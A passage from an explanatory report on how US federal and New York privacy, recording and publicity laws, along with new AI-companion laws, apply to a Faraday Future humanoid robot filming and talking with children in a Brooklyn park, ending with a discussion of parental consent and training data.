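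The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act and amended its COPPA Rule in 2025, giving companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers biometric identifiers, such as face templates, voiceprints and gait patterns, that software can use to recognise a particular person. Companies also need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to outsiders, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral.

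A robot that sends conversations to ChatGPT over the internet is probably part of an online service. It is harder to decide whether the Futurist is directed to children, since the company also sells it for reception work and research. The FTC considers how a company markets a product as well as what its terms claim, so the talk of nannies is evidence that it is. Actual knowledge may be easier to show, since an engineer steering the robot towards a singing six-year-old would almost certainly know that a child was there.

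The harder question is whether the child is using the service. COPPA defines an operator as someone who collects information from or about users of or visitors to a website or online service. A child who asks the robot a question and gets an answer is plausibly a user, but one who runs past in the background has done nothing online. COPPA therefore fits recorded conversations much better than video of a crowd, and the fit is weaker still if the recordings stayed on the robot until somebody copied them by cable.

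The amended COPPA rule has an exception for a child's spoken request, but only if the company collects no other personal information, uses the audio only to respond and deletes it immediately after. The exception would not cover a robot that also filmed the child or kept the audio for training. If COPPA applied in the park, Faraday Future should have a notice to parents and a record of each parent's consent. A log of what the robot recorded and where it sent the recordings would show whether the company needed the notice and consent.

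### The Apitor case

The closest enforcement case concerns Apitor, a Chinese company that sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. The Department of Justice filed a complaint against the company after a referral from the FTC. *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, dates the complaint to 2 September 2025.

Children used a free app to program and control Apitor's toys. On Android phones, they had to turn on location sharing to connect a toy. According to the complaint, the app contained another company's software, JPush, which then collected the phone's precise location and let JPush's developer use the data for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor allegedly did not tell parents about this or get their consent, although it claimed in its privacy policies to comply with COPPA.

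Apitor agreed to a proposed order with a $500,000 penalty, which the government would suspend because the company could not pay. Apitor would owe the full amount if it had lied about its finances. It would also have to delete the data it had collected unlawfully unless it notified parents and they consented. Such a settlement takes legal force when a judge signs it, but it is not a court's finding that the allegations were true.

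The case is most relevant to a family that buys a robot. The Futurist relies on an outside manufacturer and on OpenAI, and under the FTC's reading of COPPA, a company with a children's service is responsible even when someone else's software collects the data. The case is much less relevant to the park, because Apitor's customers had installed an app made for children, while the children in Brooklyn had installed nothing, and the dispute was about location data rather than cameras. The FTC also gave few details of its reasoning, as Law360's *Privacy Lessons From FTC Settlement With Chinese Toymaker* points out, so lawyers can't apply the case to new situations with much confidence.

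### What Faraday Future tells families

Faraday Future's *FF Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 31 March, mainly covers the company's website, app and cars, and never mentions robots or bystanders. The company reserves the right to collect "audio and visual information" and to use personal information to improve its products, which is broad enough to include robot training. But it presents the policy as an agreement with people who give it information or use its products, and a toddler on a park path has not agreed to it.

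Faraday Future also states in the policy that its products "are not directed to minors under the age of 13" and that it does not knowingly collect children's information. This is hard to reconcile with its plans for a robot nanny and its launch of the smaller Master for children. Washenko thought that another of its robots, Navi, also looked aimed at children. The policy predates the All-New Futurist, so the company may not have updated it.

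Faraday Future offers to delete personal information on request and says it generally responds within 45 days, but it first tries to match the person's details to its records. A passer-by has no account or order number to match. A parent who wanted footage of a child deleted might therefore have to send the company another image of the child so that staff could search for the face.

EAI Young Developer's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a draft dated 29 May on another Faraday Future web address, is far more careful. It covers a planned website where children as young as five could write programs and run them on robots including the Futurist. The draft treats any robot recording of a child's face or voice as personal information, even if the company later removes identifying details. The company would keep such recordings only with a parent's separate consent. It would not use children's data to train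 general-purpose AI, or to train movement and perception models for use outside the service.

That draft imposed no duty in the park, because it was not in force, still needed a lawyer's review and covered registered users rather than passers-by. But it shows that somebody at the company had thought hard about robots recording children five months before the walk. It cites earlier FTC cases against Amazon, over its Alexa assistant, and against the maker of the diet app Kurbo as examples of "algorithmic disgorgement", in which a company must delete models or algorithms built with unlawfully collected data. Faraday Future could apply the draft's standard to public outings without waiting for a court to decide whether COPPA requires it.

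### New York's privacy and recording laws

The New York Child Data Protection Act took effect in June 2025 and protects people under 18. It expressly covers connected devices, so an internet-connected robot falls under it more easily than under COPPA. The Act applies when the operator actually knows that a user is a minor, or when the device is primarily directed to minors. For users under 13, the company must follow COPPA. For users aged 13 to 17, it needs their informed consent unless the processing is strictly necessary for a purpose listed in the Act.

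That list includes internal business operations, but the Act excludes research and development from them. Faraday Future could therefore process a 15-year-old's question to answer it, but would probably need consent to keep the recording for training. This protection again applies to users, so it covers a teenager talking to the robot much more clearly than one sitting behind it.

New York City's biometric identifier law, in force since July 2021, applies less clearly to the test. It requires stores, restaurants and places of entertainment to post a sign at customer entrances if they collect data such as face scans or voiceprints. Places of entertainment include publicly owned venues that hold performances, so a lawyer could argue that the law covers a park where a robot dances. But the law protects customers, meaning buyers and potential buyers, and an open path has no customer entrance.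 Ordinary video is also exempt if nobody uses software to identify people in it and the business doesn't share it with outsiders. Faraday Future could resolve most of this uncertainty by disclosing whether the robot's software makes face templates.

New York's eavesdropping law makes it a crime for a person who is not present to record a conversation unless at least one of the people talking has agreed. Staff who stood beside the robot while it talked with a child were presumably present. It is less clear whether the law would allow the robot's microphone to pick up two parents talking quietly a few metres away while an engineer listens from an office. That might depend on where the staff stood and whether anyone meant to record the parents. The law requires no sign or form, so the best evidence would be the audio files and a list of who had access to them.

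If the company made a promotional video, an older law may matter more than any of these. Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law forbid a business to use a living person's picture for advertising or trade without written consent, which for a child must come from a parent or guardian. The law generally does not apply to news coverage. An advertisement showing a recognisable child dancing with the Futurist would normally need a signed release. Training a model on the child's picture is much less certain to count as using it for trade, because people outside the company might never see it.

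### AI companions and AI toys

Laws on AI companions could apply to the Futurist once a family takes it home. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | AI with humanlike conversation that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
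| Self-harm | The operator needs a protocol for responding | The operator needs a protocol and must publish it |
| Reminders | Tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Sexual content | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from known minors |
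| Who can sue | The state attorney general | People whom a violation has injured |

Neither law depends on whether the AI has a body. A Futurist that only explained fractions and kept no memory of the child would probably fall outside New York's definition, while one that remembered a boy's bad day at school and asked about it the next afternoon would probably fall inside both. Staff in Brooklyn hoped for a robot that develops affection, and these laws would be more likely to apply if they succeeded.

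The two sets of rules would still do little to make the robot a safe babysitter. They cover conversation and don't require a company to show that a robot can recognise choking or avoid falling on a child. The reminders to take a break every three hours would also be odd, since a four-year-old may not understand them and a robot minding a toddler can't stop watching the child.

In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, which would ban making and selling children's toys with companion chatbots for four years. The state's legislative record would show whether the bill became law and in what form. If it did, it would be more likely to affect Faraday Future's smaller robots for children than the $89,900 humanoid, which the company also sells for research.

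### Whether being in a park amounts to consent

The case for letting the robot film is that tourists in New York routinely photograph strangers' children in the background, and the law generally allows it. Requiring everyone's permission for every picture would make a park hard to enjoy. Many of the people at the Brooklyn test walked up to the robot, and some posed with it. Parents who disliked it could lead their children away.

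Safety is also an argument for including children in the training data. They are shorter than adults and change direction without warning, so a robot trained only on recordings of adults might misjudge them. Excluding all children to protect their privacy could therefore make the robot more dangerous to them.

The opposing view is that a person can accept being seen without accepting every later use of the recording. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity, meaning that whether it is fair to pass on information depends on the expectations of the setting in which someone shared it. A mother who lets her son dance with a robot expects other visitors to see him and perhaps film him, but she may not expect a company to keep recordings of his face and voice, use them to develop a product and sell the data to other developers. The robot's cameras are also easier to overlook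 than a raised phone.

This objection is much stronger for children, because a five-year-old can't understand what training a commercial model means. Parents can decide for them, but only if someone tells the parents about the training, which agreeing to a dance doesn't cover. Even then, a parent's quick decision may bind the child for decades. In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court held that the actress Brooke Shields could not revoke the consent her mother had given for photographs taken when she was ten.

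University researchers who study children normally need a parent's permission and, when the child is old enough, the child's agreement. Those rules usually don't cover a company that pays for its own product development. It would be strange if a manufacturer could record a hundred children to train its robots without telling anyone, when a psychologist would need a parent's permission to watch one child play with a robot.

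It is hard to get consent from every family in a crowd. If 80% of parents would agree, and each decided independently, a shot of five children would have everyone's consent 33% of the time, and a shot of ten would have it 11% of the time. Unless a company discarded most of its crowd footage, it would be keeping recordings of children whose parents had refused.

The better solution depends on what the robot is supposed to learn. To steer around people, it needs their positions, speeds and approximate heights, so software on the robot could turn each person into a moving outline and immediately discard the faces and voices. Faraday Future could do this for everyone and put up a sign explaining it. Learning to read expressions or answer children requires faces and voices, so for that the company should recruit families, explain the purpose and get written consent. It should also give parents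 time to change their minds before training starts, because deleting a video later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.
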